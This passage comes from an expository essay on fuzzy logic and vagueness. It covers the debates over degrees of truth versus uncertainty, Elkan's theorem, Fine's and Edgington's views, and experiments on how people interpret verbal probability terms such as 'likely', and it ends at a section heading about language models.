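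*Imprecise Probabilities from Imprecise Descriptions of Real Numbers* (Lawry, González-Rodríguez and Tang, 2009) applies the theory to words for quantities. A word is appropriate for anything within a certain distance of its typical cases, and that distance is uncertain, with a probability distribution. If the typical case of "about 6" is 6:00 and the distance is uniformly distributed between 0 and 30 minutes, then 6:15 counts as "about 6" with probability 0.5 and 6:45 with probability 0, the same degrees as in the Robert problem.

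A listener who hears that Robert came home at about 6 can conclude that he arrived within some unknown distance of 6:00. The lower probability that he was home by 6:15 is the probability that this distance is at most 15 minutes, which is 0.5, and the upper probability is 1. Lawry and colleagues proved that such bounds always match a possibility distribution if the description does not contain "not". This approach therefore gives Zadeh's result for simple sentences, but it treats each degree as a probability about how a word is used.

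If the listener already has a probability for each arrival time, the result is a distribution over probabilities. Suppose that 5:45, 6:00, 6:15 and 6:45 were equally likely beforehand. If the distance is less than 15 minutes, Robert must have arrived at 6:00. If it is longer, 5:45, 6:00 and 6:15 are equally likely. The probability that he was home by 6:00 is therefore 1 or 2/3, with an even chance of each.

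Label semantics also combines words differently from fuzzy logic. The ball is large to degree 0.6 and small to degree 0.1. Suppose the same uncertain distance governs both words. Lawry's theory and Zadeh's rules then both give "neither large nor small" a degree of 0.4. But Lawry's theory gives "large and not small" a degree of 0.5, where the min rule gives 0.6, and "large and not large" a degree of 0, where the min rule gives 0.4.

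## Whether partial truth differs from uncertainty

Lawry reads a degree of membership as a probability about how people use a word. Zadeh thought that such readings confuse how tall a man is with how sure anybody is of it. In 2004 he wrote that future historians of science may find it hard to understand why such an obvious distinction met so much resistance. Many of his critics accept the distinction but object to the rules he used for combining degrees of truth, or doubt that a degree such as 0.5 measures anything.

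### Borderline cases and missing information

A man whose height is measured at 180 cm is tall to degree 0.5 on the scale used for the Swedes. Another man, hidden behind a door, is equally likely to be 165 or 195 cm tall, so the probability that he is tall is also 0.5. Opening the door will change that probability to 0 or 1, but further measurement will not change the degree to which the first man is tall.

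In 1993 James Bezdek, an early researcher on fuzzy sets, used an example of two bottles to argue that partial truth differs from uncertainty. The liquid in one belongs to the set of drinkable liquids to degree 0.91, and the liquid in the other has a probability of 0.91 of being drinkable. A thirsty traveller should choose the first because its liquid can't be far from drinkable, while the second has a 9 per cent chance of holding something like hydrochloric acid. A Bayesian who assigned probabilities to how harmful each liquid might be would choose the same bottle. The example therefore shows that a quantity should be recorded separately from doubt about it, but it doesn't show that truth comes in degrees.

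The fullest debate on the question took place in the magazine *IEEE Expert*, which published Elkan's attack on fuzzy logic, *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic* (1994), together with fifteen replies. In one reply, "Partial Truth is not Uncertainty", Dubois, Prade and the medical statistician Philippe Smets separated two problems that people use fuzzy sets to solve. Some properties, such as "tall", hold to a degree even when information is complete. In the other problem, a statement is either true or false but somebody doesn't know which, and a degree of uncertainty expresses how plausible each answer is. They credited de Finetti with drawing this distinction in the 1930s.

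Degrees of truth and degrees of belief also combine differently. A logic is truth-functional if the degree of a compound sentence depends only on the degrees of its parts. Degrees of belief cannot work this way. In one toss of a fair coin, "heads" and "tails" each have a probability of 0.5, but "heads and heads" has a probability of 0.5 and "heads and tails" has a probability of 0. No rule that uses only the probabilities of the parts can give both answers. Dubois and Prade had proved more generally that if sentences obey all the laws of classical logic and their degrees combine truth-functionally by continuous rules, every degree must be 0 or 1.

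Even in Zadeh's own possibility theory, min is the wrong rule for combining uncertainty about sharp events. If a caller knows nothing about where Robert is, it is fully possible that he is home and fully possible that he is out, but impossible that he is both. The min rule would make it fully possible that he is both.

Two criticisms in the same issue depend on ignoring the difference between partial truth and uncertainty. In one, Christopher deSilva and Yianni Attikiouzel imagined a plane crash after which nobody knows whether a passenger, John Doe, survived. If "John Doe is alive" is true to degree 0.5, fuzzy logic makes "John Doe is both dead and alive" true to degree 0.5, which is absurd. But John Doe is not a borderline case of being alive, and the 0.5 describes only what people know about him.

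Elkan defined a watermelon as a melon that is red inside and green outside, and supposed that the evidence for red inside has strength 0.5 and the evidence for green outside 0.8. The min rule gives "watermelon" 0.5, but he thought the two pieces of evidence should support each other and give a higher value. Dubois, Prade and Smets replied that probability wouldn't give a higher value either, since "red inside and green outside" can't be more probable than "red inside". Elkan's example was about evidence, so it doesn't show how to combine degrees of truth.

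### Three readings of a degree

In 1997 Dubois and Prade distinguished three things that a degree of membership can express. It can express similarity to the clear cases of a word, so a colour might be red to degree 0.7 because it is fairly close to the red of a fire engine. It can express preference, as when a buyer finds a rent of €900 acceptable to degree 0.6. It can also express uncertainty, as when all that somebody knows about Mary's age is that she is young. Zadeh's possibility distributions are based on this last reading.

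Zadeh's theory of perceptions uses more than one of these readings. In the Robert problem, the degree to which 6:15 is "about 6" seems to express similarity. The degree to which a probability of 0.7 counts as "usually" also starts as similarity, but Zadeh then simply set it equal to the degree to which it is possible that the unknown probability is 0.7. Somebody could accept that 0.7 fits "usually" to degree 0.5 and still ask why that should measure how possible the value is.

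### Hájek's logics of graded truth

The Czech logician Petr Hájek gave graded truth a rigorous form in his 1998 book *Metamathematics of Fuzzy Logic*. He wanted a logic with axioms and proofs rather than the loose collection of techniques that engineers called fuzzy logic. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fuzzy Logic* similarly describes the subject as a family of truth-functional logics whose values are degrees of truth.

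Each of Hájek's logics starts from a rule for "and" called a t-norm, which combines two degrees of truth into one. The order and grouping of the inputs make no difference, raising an input never lowers the result, and combining a degree with 1 leaves it unchanged. Minimum and multiplication are both t-norms. Another, named after the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, adds the two degrees and subtracts 1, or gives 0 if the result would be negative.

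Hájek derived "if … then" from "and". Under the Łukasiewicz rule, "if A then B" is fully true when B is at least as true as A. Otherwise, its degree of truth is 1 minus the difference between theirs. This gives a neat treatment of the sorites paradox. Suppose "tall" is true to degree 0.5 of a man of 180 cm and to degree 0.495 of a man one millimetre shorter. Then "if a man of 180 cm is tall, so is a man one millimetre shorter" is true to degree 0.995. There are 200 such steps between 190 cm and 170 cm. Each conditional is almost true, but the losses of 0.005 add up to 1, so "tall" falls from degree 1 at 190 cm to degree 0 at 170 cm.

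With Lluís Godo and Francesc Esteva, Hájek also found a way to treat probability inside fuzzy logic without confusing it with degree of truth. If the chance of rain is 0.7, "it will rain" is still either true or false, but "rain is probable" is true to degree 0.7. Fuzzy logic can combine statements like "rain is probable", while the probabilities inside them follow the ordinary laws of probability.

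Critics had doubted that fuzzy logic was a logic at all. In the 1994 debate, the philosopher Jeff Pelletier pointed out that no list of axioms can generate all the valid sentences of fuzzy logic once it includes "all" and "some". Hájek's axioms generate a smaller set, the sentences that are valid on every suitable scale of degrees, not just the numbers from 0 to 1. Hájek's work showed that a truth-functional logic of degrees can be consistent and well behaved, but it could not show that words like "tall" and "red" obey one.

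### Large and not large

Under the min rule, a ball that is half large is also "large and not large" to degree 0.5, whereas in classical logic no ball can be both. Dubois, Prade and Smets thought this result natural for gradual properties. A man of 1.75 metres may be neither completely tall nor completely not tall, so they saw nothing wrong with "tall and not tall" being half true of him.

This defence is reasonable for a single man, because the number can be read as a sign that he is a borderline case, but it works less well for two. On the scale used above, "tall" is true of a man of 178 cm to degree 0.4, and "not tall" is true of a man of 182 cm to degree 0.4. The min rule then makes "the shorter man is tall and the taller man is not" true to degree 0.4. Nobody who understands the word "tall" could accept this sentence, however vague the word is.

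The philosopher Kit Fine had found the general problem two decades earlier, in *Vagueness, Truth and Logic* (1975). He imagined a blob on the border between pink and red, so that "the blob is pink" and "the blob is red" are both indefinite. "The blob is pink and red" is false, because the two colours exclude each other. But "the blob is pink and pink" means the same as "the blob is pink", so it is indefinite. Joining two indefinite sentences with "and" can therefore give either a false sentence or an indefinite one. Joining them with "or" can give a true sentence, such as "the blob is pink or red", or an indefinite one, such as "the blob is pink or pink".

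Fine called such links between vague words penumbral connections and argued that adding more truth values does not account for them. Suppose the blob is pink to degree 0.5 and red to degree 0.5. "Pink and pink" should get 0.5 and "pink and red" should get 0, but a truth-functional rule must give both the same value, because its inputs are 0.5 and 0.5 each time. Min gives 0.5, multiplication gives 0.25, and the Łukasiewicz rule gives 0. The Łukasiewicz rule does make "large and not large" false, as classical logic requires, but it also makes "large and large" false of a ball that is half large.

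Fine instead considered every acceptable way of making the vague words precise. A sentence is true if it is true on all of them, and false if it is false on all of them. No acceptable way makes the blob both pink and red, so "pink and red" is false. Some ways make it pink and small and others don't, so "pink and small" is indefinite.

### The exchange on t-norms

The freedom to choose among t-norms became an issue in the 2001 mailing-list debate. Zadeh had described t-norms as the counterparts of multiplication in probability. Herman Bruyninckx, an engineer at the Catholic University of Leuven, replied that the choice is completely arbitrary and makes the results arbitrary too. He had worked with people in the field and called them masters at choosing the t-norm that gave the results they needed.

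Laskey said that the axioms of probability connect the mathematics to events in the world, but that she still did not understand what a t-norm meant in the world. Her objection was not that t-norms lack axioms, since they have them too. If tests showed that a fuzzy system worked better than a Bayesian one on some class of problems, she would recommend it as an engineer, though as a scientist she would want to know why it worked.

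Zadeh answered that t-norms are needed only when events are matters of degree, as heart disease and shortness of breath are. "And" can then be defined in several ways, whereas the usual definition is enough for sharp events. This explains why there is a choice, but not how to make it. Fine's blob raises a further difficulty, because no single t-norm is right for "pink and red", "pink and small" and "pink and pink". A programmer could pick a different t-norm for each pair of words, but the degrees of the parts would then no longer determine the degree of the whole.

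Laskey later took a more generous view. She wrote that words mean whatever their speakers collectively take them to mean, so a community is free to adopt a language that follows the rules of fuzzy logic, though she expected probability to last longer.

### Elkan's theorem

Charles Elkan, a computer scientist at the University of California, San Diego, thought that he had found a deeper fault. Elkan (1993), in *The Paradoxical Success of Fuzzy Logic*, argued that a standard version of fuzzy logic collapses to two truth values. He started from the min, max and 1-minus rules and added one requirement, that logically equivalent sentences must have the same degree of truth. He then took two sentences that classical logic treats as equivalent:

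not (A and not B)

B or (not A and not B)

In classical logic, "not (A and not B)" and "B, or neither A nor B" are both equivalent to "if A then B". Under the min and max rules of fuzzy logic, they can be true to different degrees. Suppose a ball is large (A) to degree 0.3 and heavy (B) to degree 0.4. "Large and not heavy" has degree min(0.3, 0.6) = 0.3, so its negation has degree 0.7. "Neither large nor heavy" has degree min(0.7, 0.6) = 0.6, so "heavy, or neither large nor heavy" has degree max(0.4, 0.6) = 0.6.

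The two formulas give different results whenever A is less true than B and B's degree of truth is below 0.5. Negating A and B, or exchanging them, rules out other combinations in the same way. If the two formulas must always agree, any A and B must have either the same degree or degrees that add up to 1. This still allows a logic in which every sentence has a degree of 0.3 or 0.7. But if one sentence is completely true, every other sentence must have a degree of 0 or 1.

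Zadeh traced the difference between the two sentences to the law of excluded middle ("B or not B"). The first sentence is equivalent to "not A or B", even in fuzzy logic. The second is equivalent to "(not A or B) and (B or not B)". The added clause changes nothing in classical logic, where it is always true. In fuzzy logic it is true only to degree 0.6 when B has degree 0.4, so the second sentence has degree 0.6 instead of 0.7. Elkan's requirement therefore depends on a law that fuzzy logic gave up from the start.

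Most of the other defenders said much the same, some of them angrily. George Klir and Bo Yuan called it absurd to burden a system with extra requirements and then complain about its limitations. Enrique Ruspini said that Elkan had merely discovered that fuzzy logic and classical logic are different. He listed the classical laws that still hold under min and max, including double negation and the rule that "A and (B or C)" equals "(A and B) or (A and C)". Dubois, Prade and Smets wrote that no author in the field had seriously accepted Elkan's requirement, apart from a few mistaken papers.

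Elkan replied that someone simplifying a set of fuzzy rules could naturally use his pair of sentences, perhaps without noticing. This is a fair warning to programmers, who may expect rewriting a rule in an equivalent form to be harmless, but it does not show a contradiction in fuzzy logic. Bělohlávek and Klir (2007) revisited the matter with simpler proofs in *On Elkan's theorems*. *Elkan's 'Paradox' and the Correctness of Fuzzy Logic* also rejects the supposed paradox, but adds that supporters of fuzzy logic still have to explain why anyone should use it to model vagueness.

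Elkan also doubted that partial truth and uncertainty are clearly distinct. He asked whether "around 1.80 m" is imprecise in the same way as "tall", which depends on what people are like. For "tall", he suggested that the degree of truth might be the probability that people use the word, as in the likelihood interpretation.

### Degrees that obey the laws of probability

One can believe in degrees of truth and still reject min and max. Smith (2008), in *Vagueness and Degrees of Truth*, argues that any accurate theory of vagueness must allow truth to come in degrees. According to Williams (2011), Smith starts from the idea that if two people are very similar in the respects that matter for "bald", then the claims that each is bald must be very similar in truth. A sharp boundary violates this, because a single hair would change "this person is bald" from true to false.

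The philosopher Dorothy Edgington accepts degrees of this kind and calls them verities, meaning degrees of closeness to clear truth. In her theory they follow the laws of probability. The verity of "A and B" is

v(A and B) = v(A) × v(B given A)

where "B given A" is the verity that B would have if one decided to count A as true. With the blob's three degrees of 0.5, "pink and pink" gets 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. "Pink and red" gets 0.5 × 0 = 0, because someone who has decided to call the blob pink can't call it red as well. "Pink and small" gets 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, if calling it pink has no bearing on its size. One rule now gives a sensible answer in all three cases, but it isn't truth-functional, since it needs to know how the words are related.

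Edgington's rule also distinguishes cases that min scores the same. If one ball is clearly red and half small, and another is half red and half small, min makes both "red and small" to degree 0.5, although the first is the better example. Edgington's rule gives them verities of 0.5 and 0.25.

Edgington agrees with Zadeh that partial truth differs from uncertainty, but disagrees that it needs different rules. Her degrees of truth, called verities, follow the same rules as degrees of belief, yet someone who knows that a man is exactly 180 cm tall can be certain that "he is tall" has a verity of 0.5. Some of Zadeh's calculations would still hold under her rules. His 1968 formula for the probability of a fuzzy event becomes the average verity, and his lower bound on the share of Swedes who are both tall and blond stays the same, because "A and B" has a verity of at least v(A) + v(B) − 1. But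 if no ball can count as both large and small, a ball that is large to degree 0.6 and small to degree 0.1 would be neither to degree 0.3, rather than Zadeh's 0.4.

Edgington also answers the sorites paradox, holding that in a valid argument the conclusion's shortfall from full verity cannot exceed the total shortfall of the premises. A similar limit applies to beliefs. An author who is 99 per cent sure of each of 300 statements in a book should expect about three of them to be wrong, although each seems safe by itself. Keefe (2021), in *Prefaces, Sorites and Guides to Reasoning*, examines whether this similarity supports the use of degrees for vague sentences.

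In her theory, verities obey the laws of probability, so "he is tall or he is not tall" always has a verity of 1. So does "there is a millimetre at which men start to be tall", although each of the 200 candidates between 170 and 190 cm has a verity of only 0.005. It is strange for a sentence to be completely true when every example of it is almost completely false, and Fine's theory has the same consequence. The Łukasiewicz rule avoids it by giving the sentence a degree of only 0.005, but it also makes "red and small" completely false of a ball that is half red and half small. Mistakes about "and" would do more harm than the strange result about tallness in Zadeh's problems, which contain many compound descriptions.

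It is also unclear what verities are. Decock and Douven (2017) note that Edgington does not say where they come from or why they should behave like probabilities. They propose that verities derive from how our concepts, pictured as regions in a space, relate to one another. *Verities and truth-values* disputes Edgington's suggestion that verities and classical truth values are two compatible descriptions of the same thing.

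### When nobody decides

All of this would be unnecessary if Palmer were right that only the judge's ruling on the skater matters, not the degree to which she broke the law. His argument holds only if nothing but the decision affects the future, which is nearly true in a courtroom but not in Zadeh's example of heart disease. An artery that is 60 per cent blocked restricts blood flow whatever the diagnosis, even if the patient never sees a doctor. Predicting only the diagnosis would therefore miss most of what matters to the patient.

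Degrees also occur where there is no open question to settle. A contributor to the online discussion *Deleting paradoxes with fuzzy logic* pointed out that someone who says their mother was half Irish is not unsure whether she was Irish, and does not expect to learn that she was completely Irish.

Palmer could answer that plain quantities are enough in these cases. A cardiologist who knows that an artery is 60 per cent blocked learns nothing more from hearing that "the patient has heart disease" is true to degree 0.7. This is a good answer, because the existence of degrees in the world does not show that truth has degrees, any more than the existence of temperatures shows that "it is hot" has a numerical truth value. Degrees of truth are justified only if they do something the underlying quantities can't.

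Degrees of truth might be useful when somebody has to combine quantities of different kinds. Suppose a person wants a flat that is near the station and cheap. One flat is near to degree 0.8 and cheap to degree 0.3, and another is 0.5 for both. Minutes of walking and euros of rent can't be added, but these degrees can be compared. The min rule favours the second flat, by 0.5 to 0.3, while averaging favours the first, by 0.55 to 0.5.

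In this case the distance and the rent are known, and nobody has to decide whether either flat is near. Palmer granted that people may weigh degrees on the way to a decision, and here the whole problem is weighing them. The choice of rule depends on whether a short walk can make up for a high rent, so it isn't arbitrary, as Bruyninckx complained it was. But these degrees are preferences, the second of Dubois and Prade's readings, and calling them degrees of truth adds little.

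### What a membership number measures

Laskey's test for probabilities was to count outcomes. If she assigns 0.7 to many events that clearly either happen or don't, about 70 per cent of them should happen, and she can calculate how surprising any other result would be. Counting outcomes can't check the claim that a man is tall to degree 0.7. In the 1994 debate, B. Chandrasekaran, the editor of *IEEE Expert*, asked for a similar check on fuzzy logic. He argued that people can check that 2 × 3 = 6 by counting objects, so if fuzzy logic describes how vagueness really combines, its supporters should be able to show what its calculations are about.

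The three readings of a degree require different evidence. If a degree expresses similarity, it should match people's judgments of how close something is to the clear cases. If it expresses preference, it should predict which trade-offs a person will accept. If it expresses uncertainty, it should predict how the person will bet, as Walley proposed. A number that passes one of these tests may fail the others, so evidence that a curve for "about 6" measures similarity would not justify using it as a possibility distribution.

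Weiss thought that a membership function must at least put things in order, and warned that treating its numbers as more than an order risks turning them into second-order probabilities. Min and max depend only on the order, but counting also depends on the distances between degrees. Suppose one group has two people who are each tall to degree 0.5, and another has one person tall to degree 0.1 and one to degree 0.8. Zadeh's sigma-count finds 1.0 tall people in the first group and 0.9 in the second. If we square every degree, which keeps everyone in the same order, the counts become 0.5 and 0.65, and the second group now has more. "Most Swedes are tall" depends on a count of this kind, so it has a definite meaning only if the distances between degrees are real.

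Christian Freksa, a computer scientist at the University of Hamburg who otherwise defended fuzzy logic, thought that numerical degrees were hardly justified for human concepts and that a looser ordering might suit them better. Such an ordering would protect the min rule from this objection, but Zadeh would then have no answer about the Swedes.

Under any truth-functional rule for "and", two things with the same degree for A and the same degree for B must have the same degree for "A and B", so a single pair of cases can refute every such rule. Andrzej Pownuk, an engineer at the Silesian University of Technology, offered such a pair in the 2001 debate, using test scores to exclude uncertainty. Two students, Mary and Michael, each know six of the eight definitions in topic F and two of the four in topic H. Three definitions belong to both topics. Mary knows one of these and Michael knows two,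 so their degrees for "F and H" are 1/3 and 2/3, whereas min would give 1/2 for both.

Pownuk asked the list what was wrong with his calculation. One answer is that his "F and H" refers to the overlap between two topics, whereas "red and small" describes one ball in two ways. A supporter of min could therefore reject the example. Pownuk concluded that sets without sharp boundaries are common in everyday life and involve no randomness, but that current fuzzy logic does not describe them well. A better test would ask people how well "red and small" fits each of two balls that they judge to be equally red and equally small.

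## Whether people combine words and chances as the models say

Psychologists had been running tests of this kind since the 1980s. Zadeh based his theory on how people reason, not how they ought to, so the way people handle vague words is evidence about it. Thomas Wallsten at the University of North Carolina and David Budescu at the University of Illinois did much of the work. Like Zadeh, they treated a word such as "likely" as a fuzzy set of probabilities, but they measured its membership function instead of choosing one.

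### Measuring "likely" and "doubtful"

*Measuring the vague meanings of probability terms* (Wallsten, Budescu and colleagues, 1986) reports experiments in which people saw pairs of spinners, discs divided into two sectors whose areas showed a probability. For each pair, people judged which spinner a given word described better, and by how much. The researchers used these judgments to work out a membership function for each person and word. They then showed people one spinner with two words and asked which word fitted it better. The membership functions predicted these answers reasonably well.

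The answers also met the consistency conditions for a scale on which differences between degrees are meaningful. This partly answers the worry that membership degrees only rank things, at least for words about probability.

Wallsten and colleagues described the differences between people as "large but stable". Each person's functions changed little over time, but different people's functions could differ even in shape. In *A review of human linguistic probability processing* (1995), Wallsten and Budescu report that for 67 per cent of people in one study the function for "unlikely" had a peak, while for 25 per cent it fell steadily as the probability rose. When people gave the lowest and highest probabilities that a word could mean, the typical range was about 0.1 for "almost certain" but over 0.5 for "possible". In another experiment, 20 people used 111 different phrases to describe 11 probabilities.

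The solution to the Robert problem assumed that "usually" begins to apply at a probability of 0.6 and applies fully from 0.8. A listener who thinks it applies fully only from 0.9 would get a different answer from the same sentence.

Even one person's function for a word changes with the subject. The US National Weather Service let its forecasters use "chance" for rain only when the probability was between 30 and 50 per cent. When the same forecasters read medical statements, they took a "chance" that a twisted ankle was only sprained to mean 39 per cent on average, and a "chance" of life-threatening effects from a flu shot to mean 18 per cent. Bayes' rule predicts the direction of this shift, because a listener who already thinks an event is rare should end up with a lower probability after hearing the same word. Zadeh's idea that context stretches a word's meaning allows the shift but does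 not predict its direction.

The words for proportions behave similarly. Oaksford, Roberts and Chater (2002), in *Relative informativeness of quantifiers used in syllogistic reasoning*, described or showed sets of squares, such as 50 squares of which 10 were white, and asked people which of "all", "most", "few", "some" and "none" applied. They interpreted the curve for each word as the probability that people would use it. They also argued that the curve for "few" depends on which other words are available. For instance, people have less need of "few" for proportions near zero if they can use "none".

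### Zwick and Wallsten's experiment

Rami Zwick and Thomas Wallsten tested four fuzzy models in *Combining Stochastic Uncertainty and Linguistic Inexactness* (1989). Their subjects were 20 native English speakers, half of them trained in statistics. Each attended five sessions of 60 to 90 minutes. The first was for practice, and the last two repeated the second and third to check whether each person answered consistently.

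A typical question described a group of 100 people by age and asked for the chance that somebody picked at random would be "very old". Both the ages and the answers could be in numbers or in words. To answer in words, subjects chose one of seven terms, such as "good chance", "probable" or "doubtful", and could add one or two of nine modifiers, such as "rather" or "extremely", which allowed more than 600 phrases.

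Other trials, mixed in with these, measured each subject's own membership functions for the age words and the probability phrases by asking the subject to rate directly how well each one fitted each value. Rapoport, Wallsten and Cox (1987), in *Direct and Indirect Scaling of Membership Functions of Probability Phrases*, had compared this method with pair comparison, because it mattered whether a word would come out equally vague under both. Wallsten and Budescu think both methods have produced valid functions for individuals.

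Vagueness enters the four models at different points. Zadeh's 1968 definition combines exact ages and a vague event into one number, the average degree of membership. Ronald Yager thought the probability of a vague event should also be vague. For each number *p*, his model calculates how true it is that the probability is at least *p* and how true it is that it is at most *p*, then takes the smaller degree.

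The group of eight ages used to illustrate the 1968 formula shows how this works. People of 30 or under are young to degree 0.5 or more and make up 0.40 of the group, so "at least 0.40 of the group is young" is true to degree 0.5. People of 35 or over are "not young" to degree 0.7 or more and make up 0.60, so "at most 0.40 of the group is young" is true to degree 0.7.

| Probability of "young" | At least this | At most this | Yager's degree |
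|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 0.20 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.40 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| 0.55 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 0.65 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |

The best answers lie between 0.20 and 0.40, a range that includes the 0.335 given by the 1968 formula.

Huibert Kwakernaak's model is for data given in words. Suppose 60 people in a group of 100 are described only as young and 40 as old, and the question is how likely a random person is to be 30 or over. The model covers every set of exact ages that the words could describe. If all the young people are 20, which fits "young" perfectly, the probability is 0.40. If even one of them is 30, the set of ages fits only to degree 0.5, so any probability from 0.41 to 1 is possible to degree 0.5. In the fourth model, which Zadeh published in 1975, the probabilities themselves can be words.

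Zwick and Wallsten left out subjects whose answers were inconsistent, so the totals differ from model to model:

| Model | Result |
|---|---|
| Zadeh 1968 | failed for 10 of 13 people, usually by predicting too high |
| Yager | beat chance for 11 of 12 |
| Kwakernaak | beat chance for 10 of 14 |
| Zadeh 1975 | beat chance for 9 of 15 |

These results do not rank the models fairly. The 1968 definition predicts a number, which can be compared directly with a person's numerical answer, so a consistent error is easy to see. The models that predict words had to do no better than beat random choice.

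### What beating chance meant

Zwick (1988), in *The evaluation of verbal models*, explained the test with the answers of one person, Subject 8. He grouped the phrases this person used into seven clusters by the similarity of their membership functions. Yager's model produced a fuzzy probability for each question, and the cluster closest to it became the prediction. Zwick then measured how far the person's actual phrase was from the predicted cluster, and compared the average distance with the distance expected from picking one of the seven clusters at random.

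Yager's model did far better. Each of the 15 questions was asked twice, and by Zwick's count the model picked the right cluster in 15 of the 30 cases and a neighbouring one in nine. Random choice would be right about four times. Zwick also made the test harder by removing the clusters furthest from the person's answer. The model beat random choice when three clusters remained, but not when only two did. He called the results strong support for the model's ability to predict Subject 8's answers.

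But a much simpler rule also does well. Subject 8 gave an answer from the "doubtful" cluster 12 times out of 30, so always predicting "doubtful" would have been right 12 times. This rule requires knowing the person's favourite word, but Yager's model also used a lot of information about the person, namely all the measured membership functions.

The clusters also sometimes grouped phrases with quite different meanings. One contained both "good chance" and "improbable", and another contained both "somewhat unlikely" and "extremely unlikely". A model could therefore predict the right cluster without determining what the answer meant. Doing better than random choice is not evidence for fuzzy models over a good probabilistic one, since nobody proposes that people answer such questions at random.

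The subjects did not follow ordinary probability exactly either. Where it gave an exact answer, they missed it by about 0.04 on average, for example by answering 0.34 when the right answer was 0.30. This is a small error for people judging by eye, and it gives no reason to think they use some other theory. But it does mean a model should not be rejected merely for being a few hundredths out. The evidence against the 1968 definition is that its errors mostly went in the same direction.

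### Sharp versions of a vague word

Zwick and Wallsten thought that people replace a vague word with a few precise versions. A person judging the chance that somebody is very old might imagine "over 75", then "over 80" and "over 85", and see how many people each covers. If the group has one person of every age from 1 to 100, the three proportions are 0.25, 0.20 and 0.15, and "slight chance" would be a reasonable summary.

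This would explain why the 1968 formula's predictions were too high. The formula averages over all the sharp versions of a word, including very loose ones. For the eight ages, the versions of "young" run from "20 only", with a probability of 0.10, to "40 or under", with a probability of 0.65. Somebody who considered only the versions at levels above 0.5 would get an average of 0.16, about half the formula's 0.335.

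The finding is a problem for perception-based probability theory because Zadeh used the 1968 formula to interpret "usually" in the Robert problem and to define Z-numbers. He could replace the formula, and Yager's model, which did better, is also a fuzzy model built from alpha-cuts. But the probability of each sharp version is an ordinary probability, so a theorist who thinks that "old" means "older than some uncertain threshold", as Lassiter and Goodman do of "tall", can accept the whole account without degrees of truth. Lawry can too. The experiment therefore favours models that use sharp versions, some of which are fuzzy and some not, over models that average degrees.

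### Two opinions about the same event

Suppose one adviser says that an event is "likely" and another says there is a "good chance" of it. Zadeh's theory combines two possibilistic statements about the same quantity by intersection, as with the two memories of when Robert moved to London. If a probability of 0.7 fits "likely" to degree 0.9 and "good chance" to degree 0.5, the min rule gives 0.5 and multiplication gives 0.45. Min is the largest t-norm, so no t-norm can give more than 0.5 here, whereas the average of the two degrees is 0.7.

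Wallsten and Budescu report that two experiments, published in 1988 and 1990, measured people's functions for single phrases and for pairs of phrases. The results ruled out every fuzzy model of "and" that the researchers tried and supported averaging, although people differed in how they averaged.

This is good evidence against the idea that people merge opinions by intersection. It is weaker evidence about "red and small", where the two words describe different properties of one ball, so Pownuk's question about compound descriptions remains open. Averaging is also sensible when an adviser may be wrong. Somebody who trusts both witnesses should keep only the years that both allow, but doubting one of them is a reason to consider other years too.

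A later paper, *Combining Probability Forecasts*, found that, in the words of its subtitle, 60% and 60% is 60%, but "likely" and "likely" is "very likely". Averaging and min both fail to explain the result for words, because they leave "likely" unchanged. Multiplication, another fuzzy rule, fits both halves of the subtitle. Multiplying the membership function for "likely" by itself squares it, and squaring is Zadeh's convention for "very". An exact 60% has only the degrees 0 and 1, which do not change when squared. But multiplication is a t-norm, and the earlier experiments had found no support for t-norms.

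Bayesian reasoning gives another explanation for how people combine the words. Two advisers who agree and have independent evidence should make a person surer than either does alone. Starting from even odds, two independent reports that each justify a probability of 60 per cent together justify about 69 per cent. People who hear "likely" twice and conclude "very likely" are treating the words as separate pieces of evidence, while those who hear "60 per cent" twice and stay at 60 are treating the numbers as two estimates of the same thing.

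### Acting on a word

Wallsten and Budescu concluded that people keep a verbal probability vague for as long as they can, and narrow it when they have to act, because an action cannot be imprecise. In their model, a person discards the probabilities whose fit to the word falls below some threshold, then picks one of the rest at random, favoring those that fit better. They said this part of the theory needed more testing.

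The model makes a definite prediction about the caller who has to choose between two kinds of telephone call. With the earlier function for "usually" and a threshold of 0.5, the caller picks a number between 0.7 and 1, with an average of 0.86. About 27 per cent of such callers would pick a number below the earlier break-even point of 0.8 and choose the person-to-person call, although all of them understood the sentence in the same way. In the model, the vagueness of "usually" leads callers to act differently, but each acts on a single number, as Cheeseman thought people must.

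People did about equally well with words and numbers in experiments by Wallsten, Budescu and their colleagues, although Zadeh's emphasis on words might suggest that people reason better with words. These experiments repeated, with closer controls, earlier ones by the psychologist Alf Zimmer that had seemed to show an advantage for words. Zimmer argued in the 1980s that forcing people to give numbers would make their judgements worse, because language is much older than probability theory, which dates from the seventeenth century.

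People also made nearly as good decisions with words as with numbers. In one experiment, people bid for lotteries whose chances they had seen as numbers, as pictures or as words they had supplied themselves. With numbers they won 1.2 per cent more and lost 4.7 per cent less. People did worse with words in an experiment with four possible outcomes instead of two.

People can attend to different things even when the averages are equal. Their rankings of gambles followed the chances when these were given in numbers, but followed the sums of money when the chances were given in words. Wallsten and Budescu attribute this to people giving more weight to whatever is more precise. Neither the extension principle nor Walley's bounds include this effect, because both use the ordinary calculation of average gain for every probability they allow.

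### Words in forecasts and official reports

In a survey of 442 students, 65 per cent preferred to express uncertainty in words and 70 per cent preferred to receive it in numbers. People tend to read a verbal forecast as closer to 50 per cent than the forecaster meant.

*How Medical Professionals Evaluate Expressions of Probability* (1986) reports that physicians, medical students and other professionals gave 12 phrases almost the same median values. Similar group medians can hide differences between individuals, so the typical value of a phrase can be a poor guide to what a particular doctor means by it.

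Official bodies have tried to remove the problem by assigning fixed probability ranges to words. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, for example, defines "very likely" as a probability of 90 to 100 per cent. Ho, Budescu and colleagues (2017), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, instead built scales from how people already use the words. Readers understood these better than the scales of the Panel, the US National Intelligence Council and the UK's Defence Intelligence, especially when the researchers had elicited the full meaning of each term.

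This is a practical success for the idea that a word covers a range of probabilities to different degrees, and it doesn't depend on any of Zadeh's rules for combining words. It also agrees with the finding that weather forecasters did not apply their official definition of "chance" to medicine.

### How language models read the words

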